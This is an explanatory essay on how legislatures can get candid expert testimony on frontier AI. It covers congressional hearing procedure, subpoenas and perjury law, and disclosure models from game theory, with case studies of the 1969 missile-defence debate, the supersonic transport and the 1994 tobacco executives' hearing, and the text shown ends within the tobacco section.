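# How Legislatures Can Get Honest Expert Testimony on Frontier AI

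## How legislatures question experts, and why experts hold back

Expert testimony is evidence that a specialist gives to a legislature, in writing or in person, to help its members decide whether and how to make law. Committees, small groups of legislators that each cover a field, take most of this testimony. They usually do so at a hearing, a recorded meeting where members question witnesses.

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time, is a difficult subject for a hearing. A few companies build the systems, run many of the most revealing tests on them and employ many of the people who can interpret the results. Other experts hold company shares or research grants, or left a company under a contract that limits what they may say. A legislature would lose much of the best knowledge available if it turned all of these experts away, but if it hears them,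 it has to work out whether they are saying what they think.

### Facts, forecasts and value judgements

A witness may report a fact, for example that a model failed 11 of 40 safety tests in March. Committee staff can check that against the company's records, or ask a second person who saw the tests.

Forecasts are harder to check. If a scientist puts the chance of a serious accident in the next five years at 20%, neither an accident nor its absence proves the scientist wrong. Judging a forecaster's accuracy takes a long record of forecasts, and few witnesses have one. Staff can still check whether a witness believes the forecast. An email from last year in which the scientist gave the same 20% estimate would be evidence that the scientist believes it, though not that it is accurate.

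A witness may also say that a 20% risk is too high to accept. That is a value judgement that no record can settle, and legislators are at least as entitled to make it as the expert is. But experts often express such judgements in technical-sounding words like "safe" or "manageable", so members do not notice when the testimony has moved beyond the science.

In candid testimony, witnesses state what they believe, how sure they are, and any relevant facts they know that hurt their own side. Candid testimony can still be wrong. The scientist who sincerely says 20% may have misread the evidence, and a colleague who says 4% while privately believing 20% may be closer to the truth by luck. Oaths, subpoenas and closed hearings can at most reveal what a witness believes. Whether the committee can rely on that belief depends on who the witness is and what other evidence the committee has gathered.

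### The steps of a congressional hearing

In the US Congress, the committee chair, who belongs to the majority party, chooses the subject of a hearing and most of the witnesses. The minority usually suggests one or more of its own. In the House of Representatives, the minority can also claim one additional day of hearings on the same subject and call its own witnesses, according to *House Rules Which Govern the Committee Hearing Process*, a guide from the House Rules Committee. This right dates from a 1970 reform. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2013) reports that, before the reform, a joint committee had argued that hearing both sides was already normal practice and that both chambers should write it into their rules.

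Witnesses submit a written statement, typically 24 to 48 hours before the hearing, and give only a brief oral summary of it at the hearing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015). The summary customarily lasts five minutes. In a guide for members, the House Rules Committee Democrats (2011) noted that the only sanction for not filing in advance is to leave the testimony out of the printed record. House rules also ask outside witnesses to list certain interests and funding on a disclosure form.

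House rules give each member five minutes to question each witness, but committees usually apply the five minutes to the whole panel. With four witnesses, a member who wants to hear from all of them has about 75 seconds for each, including the question. The chair and the ranking member (the senior member of the minority) may designate members or staff to question witnesses for longer, up to 30 minutes a side.

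After the hearing, staff may draft additional questions for the witnesses to answer in writing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the House of Representatives* (2006). Answering in writing suits technical subjects because the witness can look up figures. It also gives the witness's employer and lawyers time to draft the reply.

Committees learn much of what they know outside public hearings. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), the standard handbook for congressional staff, describes informal contacts and voluntary briefings as the predominant part of congressional investigations, though the public rarely sees them. Committees can also question one person at length in private. In a deposition, the witness answers under oath, usually to staff lawyers. A transcribed interview is a similar session that staff or members record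 word for word, generally without the oath. According to the manual, depositions may be "more conducive to candid responses than public hearings" because they are private, and they let staff screen testimony before anyone repeats an accusation in public. For the two-year Congress that began in 2025, the House gave deposition power to every standing committee except Rules.

Committees can also hear testimony in a closed session, which excludes the public and press. The House requires one when a majority of the committee finds that testimony may defame, degrade or incriminate someone. The witness cannot stop the committee from later releasing the testimony by majority vote.

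### Subpoenas, oaths and penalties

Most witnesses come because a committee invites them. If an invitation fails, the committee may issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents, with penalties for refusal. The subpoena must stay within the committee's assigned subjects and serve a legislative purpose. Committees sometimes subpoena people who are willing to talk. This "friendly subpoena" is usually meant to help protect the witness from an employer or a contract, since the witness can say the law required the testimony.

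The majority controls the power to issue subpoenas. In most House committees the chair can now issue one alone, usually after notifying or consulting the ranking member. In the Senate in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, only the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its investigations subcommittee let the chair issue one without the ranking member's consent. In other Senate committees, a chair who lacks that consent usually needs a committee vote. A Senate minority can therefore slow a subpoena down, but a minority in either chamber normally cannot subpoena a company against the majority's wishes, because it holds neither the chair nor enough votes.

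Refusing a subpoena risks contempt, the offence of defying a legislature's lawful order. Congress has three ways to respond:

- Criminal contempt, under a statute of 1857, carries up to a year in prison. The House or Senate refers the case to the Justice Department, which asserts the right to decide whether to prosecute. A conviction punishes the witness but does not necessarily produce the information.
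- A civil suit asks a federal court to order compliance, and so can actually deliver the testimony. The Senate has a statute for this purpose. The House has relied on the courts' willingness to hear it.
- Inherent contempt allows either chamber to have its own officer arrest and hold a witness. Neither chamber appears to have used it since the 1930s.

Threatening to hold someone in contempt can work better than doing it. During an inquiry into the White House Travel Office in the 1990s, Congress received contested documents on the day the House was due to vote on contempt. Lawsuits are slower. The House sued for testimony from Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, and after several rounds of appeals the two sides settled in 2021 for a private transcribed interview.

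An oath exposes a witness to prosecution for perjury, which means willfully giving false testimony on a material matter. Perjury also requires a competent tribunal, so a quorum must be present when the witness lies, normally two members in the House and one in the Senate. Unsworn witnesses can be prosecuted for lying under a separate false-statement law, which carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. That law appears to cover interviews with committee staff as well. Both laws depend on the Justice Department to prosecute, and both require proof that the witness knew the statement was false, which is hard to establish when the statement is an opinion.

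Witnesses keep their Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate themselves, and even an innocent person may invoke it. Companies do not have this right, and individuals generally cannot use it to withhold a document merely because its contents are damaging. A committee can require a witness to testify despite this right by obtaining a court order for immunity, which bars prosecutors from using the testimony, or leads from it, against the witness. The order needs a two-thirds vote of the full committee or a majority vote of the chamber. Prosecutors can still bring charges based on other evidence or for lying in the immunised testimony.

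These protections may be irrelevant to an AI scientist, because they concern criminal prosecution and the scientist is more likely to worry about being fired, sued or quietly excluded by colleagues.

British select committees examine government departments and subjects such as science for the House of Commons. They normally begin with an open call for written evidence, so experts can contribute without being invited. Committees have around a dozen members and do not ration questions in five-minute turns, so one member can pursue a line of questioning to its end. The parties share out the chairs, so opposition members lead some committees. The committees' powers of compulsion are weak in practice. They can summon witnesses and administer oaths but seldom do either, and the Commons has not fined anyone since 1666. When Dominic Cummings, who had directed the Vote Leave campaign, refused to appear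 before a committee, the House found him in contempt in 2019 and admonished him, but took no further action.

### Four obstacles to candour

Experts hold back for different reasons, and a procedure that deals with one of them may leave the others untouched.

The problem can start with the choice of witnesses. A chair who wants a bill to pass has little reason to call an expert who has mixed views on it, and the minority will tend to choose someone who leans just as firmly the other way. Even if every witness is candid, members may come away with a false picture of what experts in the field believe. The House's minority-witness rule balances the panel between the parties, but it doesn't ensure that the panel represents the evidence fairly.

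A familiar obstacle to honest testimony is a conflict of interest, which is a stake in the outcome, such as pay, shares, funding or loyalty, that could bias what a witness says. Testimony can be biased without being false, because a witness can choose which true things to mention. Critics of the AI companies have interests too, including grants, their reputations and causes they have worked on for years.

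Fear of reprisal can silence even experts who fully sympathise with the committee. A scientist who owns no shares in their employer and thinks it reckless may still need the salary. They may also have signed a non-disclosure agreement, which forbids revealing the organisation's information, or a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticising it. Committees benefit from distinguishing fear from a conflict of interest, because protection from reprisal helps a frightened witness speak but doesn't make a witness with a conflict of interest any more forthcoming.

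The format of questioning makes testimony less informative even when no one intends it to. A witness with 75 seconds to respond to a hostile question will give a short, safe answer. Nobody asks how confident the witness is or what evidence points the other way, and the next member changes the subject.

### A worked example: the scientist who believes 20%

Economists have studied what a decision-maker can learn from an informed person who wants a particular decision. Their models leave out a lot, but they show fairly precisely when a statement is informative.

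Suppose a scientist at an AI lab privately puts the risk of a serious accident at 20%. A committee will regulate if it believes the risk exceeds 10%. Regulation would cost the employer money, and the scientist sides with the employer. The lab is one of twelve; scientists at nine of them believe the risk is 4%, and scientists at the other three believe it is 20%. The committee knows these proportions but cannot tell which kind of lab this is, so its estimate before the hearing is the average, 8%.

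Now the scientist testifies with nothing to back the statement up. Game theorists call this cheap talk, meaning statements that the speaker can make freely and the listener cannot check. If the committee took them at face value, the scientists at all twelve labs would say 4%, because that answer prevents regulation. A sensible committee foresees this, stays at 8% and does not regulate, which is a mistake by its own standard at three of the twelve labs. Had it started from an average of 12%, it would have regulated all twelve, including those whose scientists believed the figure was 4% but could not show it. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of MIT teaching notes, shows more generally that when the speaker always wants the same one of two actions, whatever the facts, the speaker's statements convey no information in any equilibrium of the game.

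Few scientists share their employer's interests so completely, and a committee can learn more from those who do not. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker and a listener who want somewhat different things, and shows that the speaker can convey a rough answer but never an exact one. Suppose a committee is choosing how strict a rule to write, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scientist knows which level would suit the committee best, but would prefer a level that is lower by an amount *b*. If the committee believed exact numbers, the scientist would understate the level by *b*. The committee would learn to add *b* back, and the scientist would then understate it further, so the scientist can credibly report only broad grades.

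The mathematics fixes how broad they are. A scientist on the boundary between two grades must be indifferent between the rules that each would bring. In the simplest version, where every level is equally likely beforehand and both sides' losses grow with the square of the error, this makes each grade wider than the next stricter one by 4*b*:

| Gap between scientist and committee (*b*) | Most grades the scientist can convey | Width of each grade, strictest first |
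|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28, 0.36 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30, 0.70 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | 1.00 |

The widths are unequal. When *b* is 0.02, a company scientist who calls for the strictest grade of rule narrows the answer to a twenty-fifth of the scale, while a colleague who says the lightest grade will do narrows it only to about a third. The model thus explains why testimony against interest is more informative without relying on the witness's character.

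How a committee frames its question can also help. Wolitzky works through an example by Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and does not care which one the buyer takes. The seller can then credibly say which is better, and the chance of a sale rises from one half to two thirds. By analogy, a lab scientist who will never volunteer that the risk is high might answer honestly when a member asks which of two dangers is worse, provided that either answer would hurt the employer equally. Wolitzky doubts that such equilibria are robust, because even a slight preference between the two answers could determine which one the expert gives.

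Documents change the problem, because a lab can hold one back but cannot easily fake it. Suppose that each lab has a test report that proves its figure. The nine labs with 4% show theirs, because a lower estimate benefits them even below the threshold, if only through lighter paperwork. Three labs stay silent, and the committee can infer that each of them is at 20%. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains how the inference proceeds in steps when there are more than two possible results. The firm with the best news discloses it, so observers infer that any silent firm has worse news. The firm with the second-best news then has a reason to disclose, and so on. Economists call this unravelling.

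In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) considered a salesman who may conceal facts about a product but may not misstate them. He proved that because the buyer assumes anything withheld is unfavourable, the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. By the same reasoning, a committee should ask for documents and treat a refusal as a sign that they contain something unfavourable.

Milgrom stated that his proof assumes the buyer can detect when the salesman is withholding information. Committees often cannot detect this. Suppose that only four of the twelve labs ever ran the test. Three got 4% and show their reports. The fourth got 20% and says nothing. The committee cannot distinguish this lab from the eight that never ran the test, whose average risk is 8%. The average across all nine silent labs is about 9.3%, which is under the threshold, so the committee does not regulate.

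Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, used this kind of uncertainty to explain why company managers withhold bad news even when revealing it would not harm the business itself. In the example, silence no longer conceals a bad result once the committee believes that more than about 44% of labs have run the test. It therefore helps to establish whether a test took place before arguing about what it found. That is a question of fact on which the committee can subpoena records, and a witness cannot safely lie about it. Outside news can also prompt disclosure. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, pointed out that after investors learn of bad news independently, managers may release their figures to show that things are less bad than feared, which reveals that they had the figures all along.

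An oath falls between these two models. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and provable disclosure as the two ends of a range, and in the middle of that range a lie is possible but carries a penalty. Under oath, the expected penalty depends on the chance that someone can prove the lie. Falsely swearing "we never ran that test" is dangerous if forty colleagues know otherwise, while falsely swearing "I think the risk is about 4%" is almost entirely safe unless an email shows that the witness believed something else.

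Milgrom's paper also applies to the five-minute rule. If the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, the salesman will present the most favourable ones, even to a buyer who understands his strategy. A lab with 40 test results and time to present three will present its best three. A careful committee can conclude only that the other 37 are no better than the worst of those three, which may leave a very wide range of possible results.

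The traditional remedy is to call a second expert with the opposite interest, perhaps a campaigner who wants regulation as much as the company opposes it. This works well when both have seen the same documents, because the campaigner will be eager to disclose any result that the company's scientist would rather leave out. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that this kind of competition can inform even a decision-maker who is too trusting to draw conclusions from silence. But a campaigner who has not seen the lab's report can only assert a figure, and would assert 20% for all twelve labs. The committee could have predicted both witnesses' statements before the hearing. Most outside experts on frontier AI lack access to internal tests, so pairing a company witness with a critic may achieve less than it appears to.

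Calling more witnesses does not always help, even when they can prove what they say. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) found that if hiding or falsifying information takes effort, one witness's openness can encourage another's. If disclosure takes effort, such as weeks spent assembling and clearing internal records, each witness may disclose less because the other is there, and the committee can learn less than it would have from one witness alone.

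## Scientists on opposing sides: the missile and supersonic aircraft disputes of 1969 to 1971

A second expert with the opposite interest is most useful when both experts have seen the same evidence. The US Senate came close to having such experts in 1969, when it was deciding whether to fund Safeguard, a network of radars and interceptor missiles meant to shoot down nuclear missiles. Several of the scientists who opposed Safeguard had advised presidents on missile defence for years, with access to secret information.

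In 1968 the Senate Armed Services Committee took no testimony from opponents of missile defence, according to *Advice and Dissent*, a 1974 book by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, who sympathised with the critics. Senator J. William Fulbright, chair of the Foreign Relations Committee, then set up a subcommittee under Senator Albert Gore Sr. that held its own hearings in 1969 and 1970. In 1969 the Armed Services Committee heard two witnesses for the system and two against, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Panofsky and York Oppose ABM* (1971).

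President Nixon announced Safeguard on 14 March 1969. It used much the same equipment as a plan he had inherited from President Johnson, but it was mainly meant to protect Minuteman, a force of 1,000 long-range US missiles in underground silos. Former presidential advisers told Gore's subcommittee that an enemy could easily get missiles past such defences, and that building the defences could start a new arms race.

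Fulbright challenged the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, to name independent scientists who disagreed. Laird sent eight names, and Gore invited four of them. One declined, writing that his opinions would be "dangerously unqualified". The other three supported deployment but did not try to rebut the technical objections. One of them, Gordon MacDonald, wanted only a very limited deployment alongside work on a better system. Gore remarked that this was close to the view of a witness who had just testified against Safeguard.

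Laird's deputy, David Packard, said he had consulted an outside physicist, Wolfgang Panofsky. Two days later Panofsky told the subcommittee that he and Packard had run into each other at an airport and talked for about half an hour. He then explained at length why he thought Safeguard was unwise.

In 1970 the Pentagon's research director, John Foster, testified that a panel of scientists, including opponents of Safeguard, had found that the equipment would do the job the Pentagon wanted. Two panel members, Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger, wrote to Senator Gore that the panel had not endorsed the Pentagon's case, and Gore invited them to testify. A month later the Pentagon released the panel's report, which concluded that a more cost-effective defence of Minuteman was possible. The senators got this far without a subpoena, by asking officials which experts they had relied on and then questioning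 those experts.

### How two scientists arrived at 5% and 25%

The best-known technical dispute concerned what share of Minuteman missiles would survive a surprise Soviet attack in the mid-1970s. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician turned nuclear strategist who supported Safeguard, estimated about 5%. George Rathjens, a former head of weapons evaluation for the government who opposed Safeguard, estimated 25% or more.

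Both were forecasting the effect of weapons that the Soviet Union had not yet built. They had to assume how many large SS-9 missiles it would have, how many warheads each would carry, how often the missiles would fail, and how likely an arriving warhead was to destroy a silo. They also disagreed about "reprogramming", in which the attacker notices which missiles have failed and quickly aims others at the same targets.

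A simplified calculation shows how much these choices matter. Suppose 500 missiles carry three warheads each and one warhead in five fails. Without reprogramming, the attacker has to aim all 1,500 warheads in advance, two at half of the 1,000 silos and one at each of the rest. With perfect reprogramming, the 1,200 warheads that work can cover every silo, 200 of them twice.

| Chance that an arriving warhead destroys its silo | Silos that survive without reprogramming | Silos that survive with perfect reprogramming |
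|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15% | 4% |
| 80% | 24% | 17% |

The failure rate in the table is invented, and neither man used exactly these inputs. But varying the inputs reproduces nearly the whole gap between their answers, with no arithmetic errors. Doty (1972), in *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?*, observed that the calculation needed only high-school mathematics and that both men would have reached the same answer from the same assumptions.

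Wohlstetter's supporters denied that reprogramming was the central issue. In a letter printed in *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972), Amoretta Hoeber and David McGarvey pointed out that he had reached nearly the same result without it, by assuming that each SS-9 carried smaller warheads, and as many of them as intelligence analysts thought it could. They complained that his opponents never answered this version of his analysis.

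The survival figures also did not settle whether Safeguard would help. Rathjens told the Armed Services Committee that Minuteman would become vulnerable sometime in the 1970s, whatever the exact date, and that Safeguard would do very little about it. Doty explained that the system could make a real difference only if the Soviets had close to 500 of the large missiles. Enough Minutemen would survive an attack by a much smaller force without any defence, and a much larger force would overwhelm the system. Supporters of Safeguard mostly discussed the danger to Minuteman, and opponents mostly discussed how little Safeguard would do about it, so senators could listen to both sides without hearing them address the same question.

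A joint written statement of assumptions would have helped, and it was feasible, because Rathjens had explained his method to Wohlstetter the day before they testified. In August 1969 Safeguard survived the critical Senate vote by 51 to 50.

### The inquiry by the Operations Research Society of America

Three months after the vote, Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America to examine his opponents' professional conduct. Operations research uses mathematics and data to compare ways of running a complicated operation. The scientists he complained about did not belong to the society, while Wohlstetter, their chief opponent, did. They declined to take part in its review, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971). The federation was itself a party to the dispute, since Goldberger chaired it.

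The society went ahead with a committee of six. The committee compared the scientists' testimony, articles and letters with the data they cited, and concentrated on how vulnerable Minuteman was, as Wohlstetter had suggested. It could not compel anyone to answer questions, and it lacked full access to the relevant information.

Its report filled the September 1971 issue of the society's journal. About ten pages gave guidelines for analysts, including advice to check how much a result changes when the assumptions change. In a 63-page appendix, the committee judged the missile debate, finding that Wohlstetter had done his calculations properly and that Rathjens had made errors and chosen biased assumptions. In a column reprinted in the Congressional Record's *The ABM Issue and the Security of the Nation*, the journalist Joseph Alsop quoted the committee's finding that Rathjens had left out data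 that would have "substantially weakened his case". The committee also criticised Jerome Wiesner, a former presidential science adviser, and the physicist Steven Weinberg for giving some calculations an official standing they did not have.

Some of these criticisms were fair. Rathjens, Wiesner and Weinberg had counted the cost of all twelve Safeguard sites as part of the cost of defending Minuteman, although the system had other purposes. Rathjens admitted he had wrongly said that Wohlstetter let the attacker replace every failed missile, when Wohlstetter had assumed that 15% of failures would not be replaced.

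But the committee did not hold both sides to the same standard. Wohlstetter had offered no analysis showing that the Soviet Union could reprogram its missiles in time, so the committee spent nine pages working out how it might. Panofsky had doubted that submarines could keep Minuteman missiles pinned in their silos by exploding warheads overhead. The committee replied that doubters had to consider every reasonable version of this tactic and show that none would work.

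It closed with a similar general rule, that supporters of missile defence had to describe one reasonable future in which the system was desirable, while opponents had to show that it was undesirable in every reasonable future. The physicist Richard Garwin objected in *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* that the rule ignored how likely each future was and what the system cost. Almost any weapon would pass this test. Garwin also pointed to a factual error that the committee had missed. Foster's office had told senators that Foster consulted the President's Science Advisory Committee before Nixon chose Safeguard, but he first raised the system with its members three days after the announcement.

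The inquiry's membership added to the suspicion. One of the six members had been a Pentagon official responsible for strategic systems during the debate, and Rathjens had once removed him from a post at another institute. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the society's officers and council voted eight to five to publish the report, which two of the eight had helped draft. The five objected that a learned society should not take on a "quasi-judicial" role, and that this one had done so without ground rules or outside review of the text. Philip Morse, the society's first president, threatened to resign if most members approved. Rathjens, Wiesner and Weinberg published a 26-page reply. The Harvard Crimson's *ABM Critics Defend Senate Presentation* (1971) quoted them as calling the report "the most outrageous performance by an American professional society" they knew of.

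The inquiry had serious defenders. Leslie Edie, the society's vice president, argued that statisticians may criticise bad statistics whether or not the person who produced them claims to be a statistician. The journal's editor noted that Rathjens had listed operations analysis as a speciality in a scientific directory. Hoeber and McGarvey said that scientists had been giving Congress careless calculations "with near impunity". Their complaint was reasonable, since no senator was likely to check the calculations and a perjury charge requires a knowing lie.

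A profession can correct testimony without punishing dissent, but it would have to work differently from this. It could publish the assumptions behind each side's figures and point out errors in the calculations, after sending every witness a draft. It would have to examine government witnesses as closely as their critics, and it should not judge whether anyone had behaved badly. Otherwise, it can deter witnesses. Donald Rumsfeld, then a counsellor to Nixon, congratulated the society's president and predicted that experts would in future be "considerably more careful" before congressional committees. Some would check their arithmetic more carefully, but Doty expected fewer scientists to be willing to testify at all.

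The corrections also came two years too late for the vote. Doty suggested that a congressional committee should instead hire a small, balanced group of respected scientists for each two-year Congress. They would help choose witnesses, question them at the hearing, require written answers and give the committee a written assessment. In exchange, they would stay out of public debate on the subjects of the hearings. He admitted that the plan would work only with the right people, and by 1969 he could think of no expert on missile defence who was still neutral.

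### Garwin and the supersonic transport

Garwin belonged to the President's Science Advisory Committee, a group of outside scientists who advised the White House in confidence. In 1969 he chaired a review of the supersonic transport, a planned airliner that would fly faster than sound. *Advice and Dissent* recounts that President Kennedy had committed the government to the project in 1963, partly because Britain and France were building Concorde. Garwin's group finished its report on 30 March 1969, according to a list of his papers kept by the Federation of American Scientists. The report recommended that the government end the development contracts and withdraw its support.

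The White House kept the report secret and continued to support the aircraft. When Representative Henry Reuss asked about it, Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, replied in April 1970 that it would be "unfortunate" to leave the impression that the report was highly critical. That spring Garwin testified to Congress against the project. He relied on public information and did not reveal what his group had advised.

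Presidents have good reason to object when their advisers testify against them. They need advisers who will speak bluntly, but it is risky to confide in someone who may later oppose them before Congress. A president who expects public opposition may appoint only loyal scientists or stop asking for advice. The adviser's confidential post also gives the testimony extra weight, even if it reveals nothing confidential. Advisers who are unwilling to stay silent can resign before they testify.

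Garwin believed that a scientist with long experience of a subject does Congress a disservice by withholding his best judgement. Members of the advisory committee were part-time and had careers elsewhere, so defending the president's policy was not their job. Garwin had already written publicly about missile defence while serving as an adviser. His *My Seven Decades of Science "Advising"* describes a 1968 magazine article he wrote with the physicist Hans Bethe as a public summary of work in the committee's panels.

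The administration had also weakened its own case for confidentiality. In 1969 it offered MacDonald, a member of the advisory committee, as a witness for Safeguard while asking the other members, almost all of whom opposed the system, to keep their views private. If a government can quote the advisers who agree with it and silence the rest, Congress gets a false picture of the advice. A reasonable rule would keep the president's papers and conversations confidential but let advisers testify to their own judgement from public evidence and correct officials who misstate the advisers' conclusions. Drell and Goldberger had corrected officials in this way over Safeguard.

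Congress ended the supersonic transport program in March 1971, before it could read Garwin's report. The American Civil Liberties Union had sued for the report's release on behalf of officers of two environmental groups. An appeals court ruled in April 1971 that the White House science office was subject to the Freedom of Information Act, and the White House released the report that August. Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1973 and gave the science adviser's duties to the head of the National Science Foundation. Several former members blamed the committee's abolition on scientists' public opposition to Safeguard and the supersonic transport, though Nixon was cutting other White House offices at the same time. A 1972 law opened many federal advisory committee meetings to the public, but Congress still had no technical advisers on the scale of the executive branch's.

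### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to supply such advice. Its governing board, which first met in April 1973, had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, according to the office's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996). Committee chairs usually requested the studies, but the board had to approve them, so the majority needed some support from the other party to commission one.

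For each study, the office's staff recruited an advisory panel of academics and interested parties such as companies, unions and campaigners. Panel members commented on the plan and reviewed drafts, but they had no vote on the text, for which the office took sole responsibility. A company could therefore point out a mistake before publication but could not block an unwelcome finding. Under this process, the scientists criticised in the missile debate would have had a similar chance to correct the record, and the staff could have told Congress where the two sides' assumptions differed without naming a winner.

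The finished reports went to Congress and the public at the same time, according to The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?*. No one could withhold them as the White House had withheld Garwin's review. They normally set out several policy options and left the choice to members, which spared the staff from making value judgements but frustrated legislators who wanted a recommendation.

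By 1995 the office had about 200 staff and a budget of $22 million, and it had produced nearly 750 assessments and other papers, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment*. Critics complained that other bodies already did similar work, and that major studies often took more than a year, so some arrived after the relevant votes. Some Republicans also thought the office's staff leaned towards the Democrats, even though the two parties had equal numbers of seats on its board. In 1984 the office had angered supporters of President Reagan's proposed space-based missile defence by publishing a paper that cast doubt on whether it could protect the population.

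Republicans won both chambers in 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and Congress's own agencies were an obvious place to start. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* reports that the Senate Republican Policy Committee argued that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of the Office of Technology Assessment's duties. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995 but never repealed the law that created it. In 2019 the House voted for $6 million to revive the office, but the effort failed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) says that a study for Congress recommended strengthening the existing agencies instead.

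Those agencies now do most of this work. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions quickly and in confidence. Its director, Karen Donfried, told the Committee on House Administration in June 2026 that nobody would learn what a member had asked. Confidentiality lets members admit what they do not understand, which few would do at a televised hearing. The service publishes its general reports, but because its memos to members are private, outside experts cannot correct them. It has tried to speed up its work with AI, but the six language models it tested did not summarise a bill accurately enough.

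The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, is closer in method to the old Office of Technology Assessment. It set up a science and technology team in 2019 and publishes long assessments, including some on generative AI. When it audits a federal agency, it sends the agency a draft and usually prints the reply, so readers can see the disagreement. It has far more staff than the Office of Technology Assessment ever had, though most of them work on other subjects.

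Staff at either agency could have shown senators in an afternoon why one scientist said 5% and another said 25%. They would find it harder to explain why two forecasts about an AI model differed if one relied on a lab's unpublished tests. Neither agency has a general power to make a private company hand over its records, so getting the test results would depend on the company's cooperation or a committee's subpoena.

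## Executives under oath: tobacco in 1994 and Nvidia in 2026

When a company won't share its records, a committee can put the company's executives under oath and ask what they know. A House subcommittee tried this on 14 April 1994 with the heads of seven US tobacco companies. About three weeks earlier, David Kessler, head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had told the subcommittee that nicotine was addictive and suggested that companies might be manipulating its level in cigarettes. If he was right, his agency had a case for regulating cigarettes as a drug.

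Henry Waxman, the subcommittee's chair, invited the executives by letter and asked at the start of the hearing whether they objected to testifying under oath. None did, and they stood and swore together, according to the transcript in Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco*. Each had about ten minutes for an opening statement, and two had an extra five. Thomas Sandefur of Brown & Williamson offered to skip his to save time, and Waxman let him. Prosecutors later warned Brown & Williamson to expect charges.

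### One question about belief

Representative Ron Wyden asked each executive whether he believed that nicotine was not addictive, "just yes or no". Six said they believed it was not addictive. James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds said that cigarettes and nicotine did not meet "the classic definitions of addiction", because they did not cause intoxication. "We'll take that as a no and, again, time is short," Wyden answered. Because Wyden had phrased the question in the negative, a literal "no" would have meant that Johnston did not believe nicotine was non-addictive, the reverse of what both men intended.

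The question had more serious flaws than its grammar. It asked what the executives believed, which no company record could directly show. It also depended on the meaning of "addictive", which they had disputed all morning. William Campbell of Philip Morris had compared cigarettes to coffee and said that 40 million Americans had quit. The seven answered in turn at the same table, so most had heard another executive's answer before giving their own.

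Waxman also failed to get definite answers about disease. He asked Johnston whether smoking caused heart disease, lung cancer and emphysema, and Johnston said each time that it may. Waxman later asked Campbell several things at once about a company's duty to investigate harm. In Frontline's transcript, Campbell replied, "Is there a question, sir?" and then explained that the question had been too long for him.

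Some of the testimony was easier to check. Campbell swore that Philip Morris did not manipulate nicotine levels, and Andrew Tisch swore that his company, Lorillard, had done no research on nicotine's physical or psychological effects. Members also asked for documents, and the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the executives reluctantly agreed to hand over animal research, internal memos and other data. When Johnston refused to include trade secrets, he was threatened with a subpoena.

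### Why perjury law did not reach the answers

Representative Marty Meehan sent the Justice Department a long memo asking it to open a criminal investigation. Prosecutors considered perjury charges but gave up on them because prosecuting someone for a "belief" is so hard, according to Bergman and Zill in *The Criminal Case Against the Tobacco Industry*.

A false statement of belief can be perjury. The Department of Justice's *Perjury Cases*, a guide for prosecutors, explains that the jury considers whether the witness believed the answer to be true. An executive who swore that he believed nicotine was not addictive, while privately thinking that it was, committed perjury if the other elements of the offence were present. But prosecutors would have had to prove what he believed when he testified and what he meant by "addictive". A company memo that calls nicotine addictive is good evidence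 of what its author thought, but the chief executive could reply that he never read it, disagreed with it, or was using an older definition that required intoxication. Courts also traditionally require more than one witness's uncorroborated word to prove perjury.

The Supreme Court's 1973 decision in *Bronston v. United States* also protected Johnston's answer. Samuel Bronston owned a company that made films in Europe. During its bankruptcy, a lawyer questioning him under oath asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he said no. The lawyer asked if he ever had, and Bronston replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." That was true, but he did not mention that he had held a large personal account in Switzerland for more than five years.

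A jury convicted Bronston, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for the court that the perjury statute does not cover a literally true answer, even if the witness means to mislead. He put the burden on the questioner to notice the evasion and ask again. One more question, such as "Did you personally ever have one?", would have forced Bronston to tell the truth, refuse to answer or lie.

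*Bronston* would not have protected the six executives if they were lying about their beliefs. It could have helped Johnston, because his remark about "classic definitions" might have been literally true whatever he believed about nicotine. A lawyer with an afternoon to question him could have asked which definition he meant, whether his own scientists used it, and whether nicotine was addictive under the Surgeon General's definition, but Wyden still had five more executives to question.

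### What the documents and Jeffrey Wigand revealed

The evidence the hearing missed came from inside the companies. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, had secretly copied about 4,000 pages of its documents. In one of them, a 1963 memo, the company's general counsel wrote that "we are in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". Thirty-one years later, Sandefur swore that he did not believe nicotine was addictive. The memo shows that the company's critics had not invented the idea, though it does not prove that he was lying.

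Lawsuits brought out documents from other companies. In 1977 a Philip Morris researcher wrote that if a planned study found withdrawal effects like those of morphine, "we will want to bury it". A 1972 industry memo described a strategy of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". That description nearly fits Johnston's answers to Waxman.

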